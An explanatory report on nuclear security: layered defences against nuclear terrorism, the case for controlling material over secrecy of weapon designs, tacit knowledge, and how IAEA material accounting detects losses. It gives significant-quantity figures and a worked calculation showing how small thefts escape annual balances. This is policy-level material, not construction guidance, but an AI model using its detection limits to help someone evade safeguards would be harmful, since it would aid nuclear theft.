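# Nuclear Security in Layers: Controlling, Guarding and Detecting Material, and What the Record Suggests for AI

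## What nuclear terrorism would require and what the layers are

Nuclear security is the work of keeping nuclear weapons and the materials needed to make them away from terrorists and thieves. It includes guards and bookkeeping at nuclear sites, police and intelligence work, and radiation detectors at borders. No terrorist group is known to have acquired or built a nuclear weapon. *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), a study that the US Congress ordered from the National Academies, the country's main scientific advisory body, covers several kinds of attack. Terrorists might detonate a weapon from a state's arsenal or an improvised device made from stolen material. They might also spread radioactivity without a nuclear explosion, or attack a nuclear plant.

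A nuclear explosive gets its energy from a chain reaction, in which splitting atoms release neutrons that split more atoms. A "dirty bomb" has no chain reaction and only scatters radioactive material. The materials it could use, such as caesium-137 and cobalt-60, have everyday uses in medicine and industry, so the National Academies consider a dirty bomb the more likely attack. It would kill far fewer people than a nuclear explosion, and much of the harm would be economic loss and fear. In *Nuclear Terrorism*, a 2005 briefing for Congress, Jonathan Medalia cites a Harvard estimate that a ten-kiloton nuclear explosion in Manhattan would kill more than half a million people at once.

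### The material

Only a few materials can sustain such an explosion, and two matter for policy. One is highly enriched uranium (HEU), in which at least 20 percent of the atoms are the isotope uranium-235. Natural uranium contains less than 1 percent. Raising that share takes an industrial plant, because the isotopes are chemically almost identical and differ only slightly in weight. The second material is plutonium, which hardly exists in nature. Reactors create it inside uranium fuel, and a reprocessing plant must then extract it from the intensely radioactive spent fuel. The extracted material, called "separated" plutonium, is much easier to handle and steal than spent fuel.

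More than 90 percent of the Manhattan Project's effort went into producing these materials, according to *Reducing the greatest risks of nuclear theft & terrorism* (2009) by Matthew Bunn, a Harvard specialist in nuclear security. Bunn concludes that no terrorist group could plausibly make its own. A plot therefore has to begin with a state's stock. According to the National Academies, a state would have to help the terrorists, lose control of its material, or collapse. Bunn thinks deliberate help is very unlikely, because investigators might trace the material back to the state, which would face devastating retaliation. That leaves theft, or purchase from a thief, which most nuclear security measures are meant to prevent.

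### The stages of a plot

Medalia divides a nuclear terrorism plot into two parts, acquiring a bomb and delivering it. These can be divided further into four stages, and different defences apply to each.

| Stage | What could stop the plot there | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain the material | Accounting, guards, barriers and staff vetting; removing the material from the site for good | Site operators, national regulators, foreign assistance programmes |
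| Move it | Police stings, intelligence, border checks, radiation detectors | Police, intelligence services, customs |
| Build a device | Surveillance of the group, its recruits and its purchases | Intelligence services, police |
| Deliver it | Port and border screening, searches, specialist response teams | Customs, coast guards, police, armed forces |

The order is not fixed. A group might cross a border before or after building anything, and it might return to an earlier stage when something goes wrong. Emergency response comes after all four stages and limits the damage of an attack. Forensic work, which links material to its source, is relevant to every stage because the risk of exposure may deter a state from helping.

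A layer is a set of measures that can stop a plot at one stage, whatever happened earlier. *The Global Nuclear Detection Architecture* (Shea 2008), another briefing for Congress, gives two reasons why several layers should do better than one. A smuggler who avoids the detectors in an outer layer may still meet one further in. A smuggler who passes one kind of check may also fail another, as when an officer searches a vehicle because the driver seems nervous, even though the radiation detector did not go off. If the layers fail independently, two layers that each stop half of all attempts let through one attempt in four. Independence is a large assumption, because one corrupt official with duties at both a storage site and a border post could defeat both layers at once, which would bring the figure closer to one in two.

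### Safeguards, physical protection and border detection

People often run three of these activities together, because all three concern the same material. They have different opponents.

Safeguards are directed at governments. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body in Vienna, inspects nuclear sites and checks countries' records of nuclear material to detect whether a state has diverted any to weapons. Its inspectors do not guard material or arrest anyone; they report what they find, and other governments decide what to do. The nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty do not have to open their military stocks to inspection. These states include the United States and Russia, which hold by far the most weapons-usable material.

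Physical protection is meant to stop thieves and saboteurs, including a site's own employees. It consists of guards, barriers, alarms, vetting and response forces, and the country that holds the material is responsible for it. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets the rules for civilian sites, while the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Department of Energy, runs many of the programmes that help other countries secure or eliminate material. The IAEA has a lesser role, publishing recommendations and organising reviews. By Bunn's account in 2009, those reviews had reached only a small fraction of the key sites. A country could therefore satisfy the inspectors and still guard its material badly. Bunn described some sites at that time as having no more than a night watchman and a chain-link fence.

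Border detection is meant to catch material that thieves have already got past the guards. Customs officers look for it in transit, among a vast flow of lawful goods and travellers. In the United States, Customs and Border Protection, part of the Department of Homeland Security, does this work. Shea lists further programmes in which the Departments of Energy and State equip foreign ports and border crossings. When a detector sounds an alarm, someone still has to interpret it, stop the vehicle and seize the material. According to the National Academies, the Federal Bureau of Investigation investigates the networks behind nuclear terrorism plots. These investigations can lead to an arrest without the use of a detector.

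Bunn observes that stolen material could be anywhere once it has left its site, and that it is small and gives off too little radiation for border officials to find easily. He accepts that a defence in many layers is necessary but sees the greatest leverage in the first, when the material is still at a known location.

### How the idea of layers grew

Concern about theft of nuclear material is older than the idea of layered security. *Five Eras of Nuclear Terrorism* (Roth 2024), a history appended to the National Academies' study, begins with the attack on the 1972 Munich Olympics, which showed what a small, well-armed group could do. The IAEA then began drafting recommendations on guarding nuclear material, and governments negotiated a convention on physical protection, whose security duties at first covered only civilian material in international transport. Governments did not treat nuclear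 terrorism as an international priority until the Soviet Union collapsed.

The Soviet collapse left weapons and material at sites whose guards, budgets and institutions were failing. From 1991 the United States paid for emergency repairs through the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, also called Nunn-Lugar after the two senators who sponsored it. Almost all of this work was at the source, and Roth judges that it brought dramatic improvements. By the end of the decade the Department of Energy had added detectors at Russian crossing points, the first of which opened at Moscow's Sheremetyevo airport (Downes and Hobbs 2017, *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*). The detector programme was called Second Line of Defense, the first line being the guarded site and the second the border.

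The attacks of September 11, 2001 brought money and urgency, but also much disorder. Several US departments bought detectors and started their own screening programmes, and experts complained that nobody was coordinating them. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had by then recommended a layered approach for protecting military assets. In February 2005 Medalia described "layered defense" as the architecture of the whole American response, from threat reduction in the former Soviet Union, through cargo screening at foreign ports, to the US border. Two months later President Bush created the Domestic Nuclear Detection Office to coordinate the detection work. The office counted 72 programmes that contributed to detection, costing more than $2.2 billion in 2006, and sorted them into layers abroad, at the border and in the interior.

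By then, the word "layers" had two senses. Medalia's layers include guarding material at its source, while the detection office's are mainly opportunities to find something in transit. A government could therefore add several layers in the office's sense without making theft harder.

International law developed over the same years. The United Nations Security Council's Resolution 1540 required every state to provide "appropriate effective" security for any weapons or related materials it held. In 2005 the parties to the physical protection convention agreed to extend it to civilian nuclear facilities, and in 2006 the United States and Russia launched the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism. Four summits between 2010 and 2016 brought dozens of national leaders into the effort. But Roth also records setbacks. The sharpest was in the oldest part of the system, the joint work at Russian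 sites, which stopped in 2014 after Russia's first invasion of Ukraine. High-level attention faded once governments had carried out their summit pledges, and the Global Initiative is now suspended.

### How likely is it?

The case for spending on nuclear security depends partly on how likely nuclear terrorism is, and specialists disagree widely about that. Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, wrote in a 2004 book that a nuclear terrorist attack on a major city within a decade was more likely than not unless governments did more. Bunn built a mathematical model that estimated a 29 percent chance of nuclear terrorism over ten years. John Mueller, a scholar of international relations, called the likelihood that terrorists would come up with a bomb "vanishingly small".

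Allison (2009), in *A Response to Nuclear Terrorism Skeptics*, first cites evidence that terrorists have wanted nuclear weapons. Osama bin Laden called acquiring such weapons a religious duty, and met two Pakistani nuclear scientists shortly before the 2001 attacks. Bunn adds that al Qaeda repeatedly tried to buy nuclear material and carried out preliminary tests with conventional explosives in the Afghan desert. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had also sought nuclear weapons. Allison and Bunn both cite 18 confirmed cases of theft or loss of plutonium or HEU. In nearly all known cases, nobody had noticed the material was missing until the authorities seized it, which suggests that other thefts may have gone undetected. Both also cite government studies that concluded a capable group with enough material might be able to build a crude bomb.

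Mueller's side reads much of the same record more sceptically, and a chapter from the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation in Washington, sets out the case. The known thefts of HEU add up to less than 16 pounds, far too little for a bomb, and almost all the thieves were caught while looking for a buyer. The only real demand seems to have come from government agents running stings. The evidence on al Qaeda is also thin. A computer recovered from the group showed a budget of $2,000 to $4,000 for research on unconventional weapons, apparently none of it nuclear, whereas Aum Shinrikyo spent about $30 million on nerve gas alone. Witnesses dispute whether al Qaeda's best-known attempt to buy uranium, in Sudan around 1993, took place.

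Neither reading of the thefts is conclusive. The 16 pounds is a minimum because it excludes thefts that nobody noticed. The absence of buyers is weaker evidence than it looks, because a successful sale would not show up among the arrests. The sceptics seem to be right that al Qaeda made little progress, but a small budget does not rule out serious intent.

Much of the numerical gap comes from how each side combines the obstacles. Mueller listed 20 steps an atomic terrorist would have to complete. If the chance of success at each step is one in two, the overall chance is about one in a million. If it is one in three, the overall chance is about one in 3.5 billion. Allison objects that some of the steps are unnecessary and that others come before any attempt to get material, so a group that had reached that point would already have completed them. Mueller also assumes that the owners would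 notice that the stolen material was gone, which the seizures contradict.

Downes and Hobbs doubt that anyone can quantify the risk. They found published estimates of the yearly probability ranging from one in three billion to more than one in two. The upper figure is Allison's estimate for a decade, which they misread as annual. Spread evenly over ten years, it comes to about 7 percent a year, still some 200 million times the lowest estimate. Bunn's model assumes a 20 percent chance that a group seeking material on the black market would succeed, but that assumption is based on the experience of two groups, al Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, both of which failed.

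The years without an attack provide only weak evidence about which estimate is right. If Bunn's 29 percent per decade were correct, two decades without an attack would still occur about half the time. The physicist Richard Garwin told Congress in 2007 that the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city was 20 percent a year. If he were right, the chance of no such explosion since then would be little more than 1 percent. Allison's forecast is harder to test because it applied only if governments made no further effort, and they made some. NDU Press (2018) reports a related argument from the investor Warren Buffett that a 10 percent yearly risk lasting 50 years makes an attack almost certain. The calculation is sound, but the result depends on the 10 percent assumption. At a yearly risk of one in three billion, the chance of an attack over the same 50 years is about one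 in 60 million.

The disagreement over policy is narrower than the disagreement over probability. Allison argues that the consequences would be so great that it hardly matters whether the probability is 1 percent or 20 percent. The Cato Institute chapter objects most strongly to the policies that fear of the bomb has been used to justify, above all the Iraq war, but accepts that sensible, cost-effective measures to lower the probability further may be worthwhile. In 2024 the National Academies foresaw no imminent attack with a nuclear explosive, though they thought the number of groups with a motive was probably growing. Even Downes and Hobbs, who reject Bunn's 29 percent as a forecast, see value in his model as a way to structure the problem. It breaks a plot into parts that policy can act on, with the security of the material as the chokepoint.

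## Deciding what to control: material rather than weapon designs

To keep terrorists from building a nuclear explosive, a government can try to withhold the knowledge of how to build one or the material needed to build one. Governments have done both since 1945, but most nuclear security effort goes into controlling the material. The usual argument for this emphasis has three parts. First, basic knowledge of how nuclear weapons work has spread, and nobody can take it back. Second, making weapons-usable material takes large plants that other governments can see. Third, the material is physical, so its owner can count, guard and remove it.

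### What the United States published in 1945 and 1946

The United States gave away part of the secret by using the bomb. The Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of Information* calls the Hiroshima explosion the first "declassification" of atomic energy information. Scientists in every later programme have known from the start that a bomb is possible, which the wartime scientists did not know.

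The third declassification came after Nagasaki, on August 12, 1945, when the government released a history of the Manhattan Project by the physicist Henry Smyth. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, the Smyth Report described the secret sites and the basic physics of fission and chain reactions. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had commissioned it and had an adviser write rules for what it could include. Groves and several leading physicists then checked that it would not help anyone build a weapon, as the US Department of Energy's *Nuclear Energy and the Public's Right to Know* recounts. Smyth explained in the preface that the report was published because citizens are responsible for their nation's policy and can judge it wisely "only if they are informed". The government thus published the general science and withheld the details of construction.

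In March 1946 a board of consultants to the State Department looked for something that an international body could control, and settled on uranium. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) started from the view that secrecy offered no adequate defence, because competent scientists throughout the world already knew the basic science. Uranium, however, is the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction, so the problem had "definable boundaries". The consultants wrote that protection would have been vastly more difficult if clay or iron had worked as well.

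Negotiating a control plan would mean disclosing some information. The committee that supervised the board, led by Dean Acheson, judged in its covering letter that the disclosure might save up to a year for a country otherwise able to build a bomb in five years, but would save no appreciable time in a slower programme.

The consultants thought that every stage from raw material to weapon needed some control, and that no single point would be reliable alone. Inspecting one enrichment plant of the kind then in use would take about 300 inspectors, and they expected inspection to fail as long as rival nations owned the plants. Their work, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, therefore proposed that an international organisation take over all "intrinsically dangerous" activities. The Soviet Union rejected the version that the United States presented to the United Nations. One explanation, reported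 in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), is that Soviet leaders saw it as an attempt to cement American dominance. The later safeguards system still focused on material but left the plants under national control.

### Restricted Data and the *Progressive* case

Congress had meanwhile passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created a category of secret information called Restricted Data. The 1954 Act kept the category, which covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (the law's term for plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it belongs to the category from the moment someone produces it, even if that person has never seen a classified document. It stays there unless the government decides to remove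 it.

The hardest test of this rule came in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written an article on how the hydrogen bomb works for *The Progressive*, a political magazine, and said that all of it came from unclassified sources. The editors sent a copy to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy, and the department replied that much of it was Restricted Data. When the magazine decided to publish anyway, the government sued, and the trial judge granted an injunction against publication (Warren, 1979, *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*).

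The editors argued that any diligent reader could find the same facts. The government answered that scattered facts can become dangerous when someone who understands them combines them. Warren largely agreed, and also found concepts in the article that did not appear in the public literature. Morland had needed enough expertise to recognize relevant information and ask the right questions. The article would probably not serve as a "do-it yourself" guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes a large, sophisticated industry and a skilled staff. But it might help a medium-sized country avoid some approaches that don't work.

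The injunction did not keep the secret from getting out. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, physicists at Argonne, a government laboratory, wrote to a senator identifying published sources that revealed it. The Department of Energy classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it. Another newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a private citizen, that also disclosed the secret. The government dropped its lawsuit, and *The Progressive* ran the article in November 1979. A court could restrain one magazine but not everyone who had access to the same libraries, and the lawsuit gave some of them a reason to publish. The case is weaker evidence about terrorism, since a hydrogen bomb is far beyond anything a terrorist group could attempt.

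Later governments voluntarily released more information. A reviewer for Secrecy News (2021), who played a minor part in Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary's Openness Initiative of 1993–97, calls it the biggest break in nuclear secrecy since the Smyth Report.

### The Nth Country Experiment

Before the *Progressive* case, a weapons laboratory had already tested how much the open literature revealed about bomb design. From 1964 to 1967, the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, had young physicists try to design a nuclear weapon using only unclassified sources. The test was called the Nth Country Experiment, after analysts' term for whichever country might get the bomb next. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that obtains and publishes government records, has published what is now public about the experiment.

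David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished their doctorates, began the work. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the next year. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), the laboratory wanted capable physicists who were unfamiliar with nuclear weapons. They could use the open literature and unclassified computing help, but had to avoid all contact with classified information. They communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, so that facial expressions couldn't reveal whether they were on the right track. The laboratory expected the project to take a year, but it took three, with the participants working part-time. The published conclusion was that a government with nuclear ambitions and limited resources could develop a "credible" weapon.

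However, the physicists had no nuclear material, made no parts, and finished with a hypothetical test. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the report, placed them in the top quarter of American physics PhDs and doubted that just any three physicists could have succeeded. They also had a weapons laboratory's library and computers, and they noted possible security leaks at the laboratory, the substance of which is still classified. They were designing for an imagined government that had its own factories, and the declassified pages identify production of the nuclear material as the major expense. The experiment is good evidence that secrecy about designs will not stop a competent state, but it gives no evidence on whether a terrorist group could turn a design into a working device.

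### Who can make the material

Other specialists, including Stanev and Fetter in *Estimating the Amount of Nuclear Weapon-usable Material Outside Government Control* (2017), share Bunn's judgement that terrorists could not make their own material.

But the idea that production needs a huge, conspicuous plant dates from the 1940s. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) quotes R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at MIT and former State Department adviser, who compares the wartime plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, with a later centrifuge plant. The Oak Ridge plant employed about 12,000 people at its peak, covered 44 acres and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could use gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that separate isotopes, to build a plant able to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year.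 It would fit in a school cafeteria, and in 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million.

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, draws on the history of 21 centrifuge programmes to argue that even developing countries may now be technically able to make their own weapons material, and that centrifuges make a secret programme extremely hard to detect. In *3 Questions*, an MIT News interview about the study, Kemp concluded that there is now "really no way to stop countries" from producing suitable centrifuges, and that policy should address why they want weapons. Carl Robichaud, who funds work on nuclear risk, reaches a similar view in the magazine Asterisk. Robichaud accepts that HEU and plutonium are the limiting factor in making a bomb, but thinks only nine countries have one mainly because most others weighed the benefits and drawbacks and decided against it.

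This is a serious objection to relying on material controls against states. It matters less for terrorists, whose main obstacle seems to be running a long technical programme, which has defeated some governments. Money is a smaller obstacle, since Kemp's $20 million is less than Aum Shinrikyo spent on nerve gas. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) describes Libya's attempt, which began in the early 1980s with help from a foreign expert. Libya later bought enrichment technology from the smuggling network of A. Q. Khan, a central figure in Pakistan's weapons programme, and ordered 10,000 centrifuges. When it gave up in December 2003, it said it had produced no enriched uranium, and the inspectors found nothing to contradict this. A group in hiding, without a state's money or import companies, would probably do worse. So terrorists still depend on a state's stock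 of material, even though a plant that makes it no longer has to be large or easy to see.

### How well anyone can count it

A spy can copy a weapon design without removing the original, but stealing a kilogram of plutonium leaves the site a kilogram short, which a good enough inventory should reveal.

In practice the inventories have large gaps. Stanev and Fetter report that the United States estimates it produced or otherwise acquired 111,700 kilograms of plutonium, but current stocks and known removals account for only 109,300. There is no evidence that anyone stole any of the missing 2,400 kilograms, about 2 percent of the total. Most or all of the gap probably arose because the government overestimated past production and underestimated how much plutonium went into waste. Russia publishes no comparable accounting, and specialists generally believe its uncertainties are larger. Official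 accounts therefore cannot set a useful upper limit on how much material has escaped.

Stanev and Fetter estimated from reported seizures that 90 to 250 kilograms of material is missing, enough for up to ten weapons. The estimate is fragile because it assumes that police recover nuclear material at roughly the same rates as drugs, ivory and stolen art. Their simplest calculation, which assumes nothing about the recovery rate, gives a 50 percent chance that less than 20 kilograms is missing. Material is easier to track than knowledge, since nobody could attempt a similar estimate for copies of a document, but its owners have counted it less well than the word "countable" suggests.

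### What the documents leave out

The case for secrecy does not depend on keeping every fact hidden. In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that written information is only part of what a weapon builder needs. They distinguished explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, from tacit knowledge, which nobody has put into words and perhaps nobody can (Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their definitions). Their example is riding a bicycle, which few people could teach in writing.

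MacKenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a summary for newspaper readers, rely mainly on what happened when states tried to copy the American bomb. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, gave the Soviet Union a sketch and a detailed description. Soviet physicists were among Europe's best, and Stalin gave them top priority, but copying the bomb took them four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. Britain also took longer than the Americans, even though some of its scientists had worked on the original. If much of the skill exists only in people, it can die with them. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, lists this loss of skill among the ways to make disarmament hard to reverse.

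The Soviet case is not clear-cut. The country also had to build a plutonium industry in a war-ruined economy, as MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge, so missing skills account for only part of the four years it took to build a bomb. The bomb also came sooner than Washington expected. An American intelligence report in 1949 named mid-1953 as the most likely date, but the first Soviet test came only months after the report.

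Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013), describes the second US weapons laboratory, which opened at Livermore in 1952. The staff had material and all the written knowledge of Los Alamos, but their first two tests failed. They were also trying unfamiliar approaches, which would have made failure more likely anyway. Dennis also cites press reports that China gave Pakistan bomb blueprints and enough HEU for two weapons in 1982. The gift seems to have done little to speed up Pakistan's own programme.

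Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge slows a programme, causing more early failures and higher costs, but does not stop it. The barrier is not permanent either. Copying DNA in the laboratory once depended on a technician with "golden hands", but laboratories now buy a machine that does it. Acheson's committee and Judge Warren had also valued secrecy because it gained time.

The Khan network's sales illustrate that a weapon design may achieve little by itself but can spread easily. In late 2001 or early 2002, the network gave Libya documents on designing and manufacturing a nuclear weapon. The IAEA later found that Libya could not design or make the components, and saw no sign that it had tried. The inspectors were more worried that much of the network's sensitive information, including some on weapon design, was in electronic form and so was easy to copy.

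Switzerland soon faced that problem. Its investigators had seized weapon plans from a family whom prosecutors accused of supplying parts for Libya's programme. In 2007 the government had the files destroyed, about 100 binders in all. President Pascal Couchepin said they must not reach "a terrorist organisation or an unauthorised state" (Expatica, 2008). A month later a Washington research institute alleged that the files had included an electronic design for a Pakistani weapon. According to the Arms Control Association's *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence*, the same design had reportedly turned up on computers in Bangkok and several other cities. Swissinfo's *Pakistani nuclear expert denies supplying plans* describes an interview in which Khan denied any involvement with the plans. If the report about other copies is right, destroying the Swiss files did little to keep the design from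 spreading.

The United States still classifies weapon designs, including those more than half a century old. When the Department of Energy released its papers on the Nth Country Experiment, it removed the technical findings and even the list of public sources the physicists had read. A list of useful sources would presumably spare a reader much of the sorting that Warren thought took expertise. The same concern applies to AI companies' filters on nuclear questions. The National Security Archive has appealed against some of the deletions but agrees that design information deserves special protection.

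### Could a group with the material finish the job?

The importance of controlling material depends on what a group could do once it had enough. Wier and Bunn (2006), in *Terrorist Nuclear Weapon Construction*, call a nuclear attack perhaps one of the hardest missions a terrorist group could attempt. But if a highly capable group had enough material, they see "few grounds for confidence" that it would fail. Two American nuclear scientists, Peter Zimmerman and Jeffrey Lewis, also argued in 2006 that a skilled team with HEU could build a crude weapon inside the United States for less than $10 million. Waterman (2006), reporting their claim for the news agency UPI, notes that they too considered getting the material the most important obstacle.

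A review essay in the *Journal of Conflict Studies* (2006) calls the threat of a bomb that terrorists build themselves "greatly exaggerated", though not insignificant. The sceptics' best evidence is how much bomb-building has depended on tacit knowledge. Soviet physicists needed four years to build a bomb even with a stolen description, so a small group in hiding should find the work very hard.

That comparison has a weakness. States wanted arsenals of reliable weapons that their armed forces could deliver, while a terrorist group might settle for a single crude device that might not work. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that their research does not rule out the possibility that people willing to take short cuts could make a crude device "reasonably quickly". South Africa's programme did this to some extent, though with a state's resources, and American intelligence followed it in reasonable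 detail. Selden, from the Nth Country Experiment, later thought a terrorist group could succeed if it was "really technically savvy" and had "a lot of resources".

No group is known to have had enough material to try building a device, so the question has never been tested directly. Wier and Bunn are more convincing on the narrow point of whether a group could do it, since the sceptics' cases show that the work is slow and difficult but not that it is impossible. The sceptics are right that a group could still fail after a successful theft, and that police would have more time to find it. The disagreement matters less for policy than it seems to, because keeping material away from terrorists works in either case. That measure is almost the only reliable defence if a device is easy to build, but governments have a second chance when it fails if building one is hard.

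### What each kind of control costs

Keeping one more fact secret costs very little, but the United States spends roughly $20 billion a year on classification, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books, though that figure covers government secrets of every kind. Secrecy also hampers public debate. The editor of *The Progressive* argued that citizens could not judge nuclear policy if officials decided what they could read about it. Warren replied that they did not need technical details for that. His reply is persuasive for construction details but less so for a category as broad as Restricted Data.

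The larger drawback is that a government cannot make information secret again once it is out. A government can even release the information itself. In 2006 it emerged that US agencies had posted detailed technical papers from Saddam Hussein's nuclear weapons programme on the web. An agency can take such papers down, but it cannot retrieve the copies people have already made.

Guards, inventories and secure transport cost money every year for as long as the material exists, but many failures can be reversed. A badly protected site can get better protection, police can recover stolen material, and a country that gives up its stock no longer has to guard it. It therefore makes sense to keep construction details secret to delay weapon builders, but to spend most of the money on securing the material. However, the authorities can only search for stolen material if they know it is missing, and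 the record of seizures suggests that they often do not.

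## Accounting for material: how safeguards detect a loss

To notice that material is missing, someone must know how much there was. The operator of each nuclear site keeps the records, and in most countries IAEA inspectors check them on behalf of other governments. As in a shop's stocktaking, staff record what comes in and goes out, count what is left, and compare the count with the records. This works well for items they can count, such as fuel rods and sealed cans, but less well for powders and liquids, which they have to measure. It cannot reveal the loss of material that was never recorded.

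### From declaration to inspection

The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires every member except the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The agreement covers all the nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities. Iran's has been in force since 1974, and the country has declared 22 facilities under it, according to a June 2026 IAEA report.

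The state first describes the design of each facility, so that inspectors know where material enters, stays and leaves. It then regularly reports the quantities, which the operator determines by weighing the material, analysing samples and measuring radiation. Usually once a year, the operator also measures all the material on site and compares the total with the records. Specialists call this closing the material balance.

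Inspectors then verify the result by comparing the operator's records with the state's reports, counting items, and measuring some of the material themselves. They also check that the plant still matches its declared design, because a government could use a secretly altered plant to process undeclared material.

Between visits, inspectors rely on seals and cameras. An intact seal on a container means nobody has opened it since the last measurement, so inspectors do not need to measure the contents again. Cameras record movements in places such as storage halls. The aim is "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken record of where the material has been since it was last measured.

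Inspectors cannot look for every missing gram, so the IAEA sets two targets. A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make a bomb. A timeliness goal is how soon inspectors should be able to detect that one significant quantity is missing.

| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg of plutonium | One month |
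| Fresh HEU | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium or HEU in spent fuel | As above | Three months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235, or about 10 tonnes of natural uranium | One year |

The uranium figures include only uranium-235, so the total weight depends on how enriched the uranium is. At 60 percent enrichment, one significant quantity of HEU is about 42 kilograms of uranium. The time limits are shorter for material that a state could turn into a weapon more quickly.

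The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) describes timeliness goals as performance targets for how often and how intensively inspectors need to check. A one-month goal therefore commits inspectors to frequent checks on HEU, but it does not guarantee that they would notice a loss within the month. At some plants, the measurements are not good enough to detect a loss that quickly.

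### The material balance

Closing the balance produces one figure, the material unaccounted for:

**material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock**

Suppose a site starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships 30. It should hold 110 kilograms. If the staff measure only 109, one kilogram is unaccounted for. Someone may have stolen it, but it may also be in the waste or stuck inside the equipment, or somebody may have written down a wrong number. Often the measurements are just slightly off, so the unaccounted-for amount can also be negative, as if the site had gained plutonium.

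At a large plant, small measurement errors add up to a lot of material. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and its annual balance has a standard error of 1 percent, that error is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Even if nobody has taken anything, the material unaccounted for will differ from zero by more than 80 kilograms in about one year out of three.

The plant therefore has to decide how large a gap should raise an alarm. If it accepts a false alarm in 5 percent of years, the threshold is 1.645 standard errors, or about 132 kilograms. If exactly that much is missing, the measured gap is as likely to fall below the threshold as above it, so the alarm goes off only half the time. For a 95 percent chance of detection, the loss must be larger by another 1.645 standard errors. It would then be 3.29 × 80, or about 260 kilograms, which is some 33 significant quantities.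 The theft of a single significant quantity would raise the chance of an alarm only from 5 percent to about 6 percent.

With better instruments, the smallest loss the plant can detect falls in proportion to the measurement error. Halving the error would reduce it to about 130 kilograms, which is still 16 significant quantities.

Closing the balance more often also helps. The same plant handles about 667 kilograms in a month. If the standard error is still 1 percent, or 6.7 kilograms, a loss of about 22 kilograms in that month has a 95 percent chance of raising an alarm. The plant also learns of the loss within weeks, when it might still be possible to find the material.

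The gain is smaller than it looks, for two reasons. The first is that twelve tests a year, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, give a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm. Reducing that to 5 percent a year requires a higher threshold, which raises the detectable loss in one month to a little over 28 kilograms. The second is that a loss may be spread over many months, none of which looks unusual. If the measurement errors were random, they would partly cancel when the monthly figures were added up, and the plant could detect a loss of about 76 kilograms over the year. But an instrument that reads slightly high in January probably still does in December, and errors of that kind accumulate. If they account for the whole 1 percent, the detectable loss over a year is back at 260 kilograms. Frequent balances are therefore most useful against a sudden theft. They are also expensive,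 since measuring everything inside a plant may mean stopping it.

Seals and cameras help by reducing the amount of material that anyone has to measure. If most of a site's plutonium is in sealed containers, inspectors can count the containers and check the seals. The 1 percent error then applies only to the material that the plant is processing.

Seals and cameras work only while their record is unbroken. A broken seal shows that someone opened a container but not how much they removed, and a new camera cannot show what happened before it was installed. Inspectors can sometimes make up for a gap by measuring everything again, but not always. In June 2022 Iran removed the cameras and other monitoring equipment that the IAEA used to check compliance with the 2015 nuclear deal. The IAEA (2025) reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stocks of centrifuges,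 heavy water and uranium ore concentrate, and that it would not be able to restore it.

### Who would notice a theft

Because a government could falsify its accounts, IAEA inspectors bring their own instruments, seals and cameras. But the operator's own accounting is the most likely to reveal a theft, because operators see the material every day and inspectors see it only occasionally. Military stocks outside international inspection are covered only by national accounting.

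Theft also has to be detected faster than diversion by a government. A government still has to turn the material into a weapon, so catching it within a month may be soon enough, but a thief could be in another country by the next day. An operator can count containers every day, weigh them whenever they change hands, and require two people to sign for each transfer. If a container is missing, the guards can close the gates at once.

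The record of seizures suggests that accounting has often failed to detect losses, and the worked example shows one reason why. Stanev and Fetter list 21 seizures of weapons-usable material between 1992 and 2015, totaling just under 20 kilograms, a quarter of the standard error in a single year's balance at the imaginary plant. Careful staff at a large plant could have closed their balance every year and missed all of these thefts. A daily count might have caught a thief who took whole containers, but not one who took a little from material in process.

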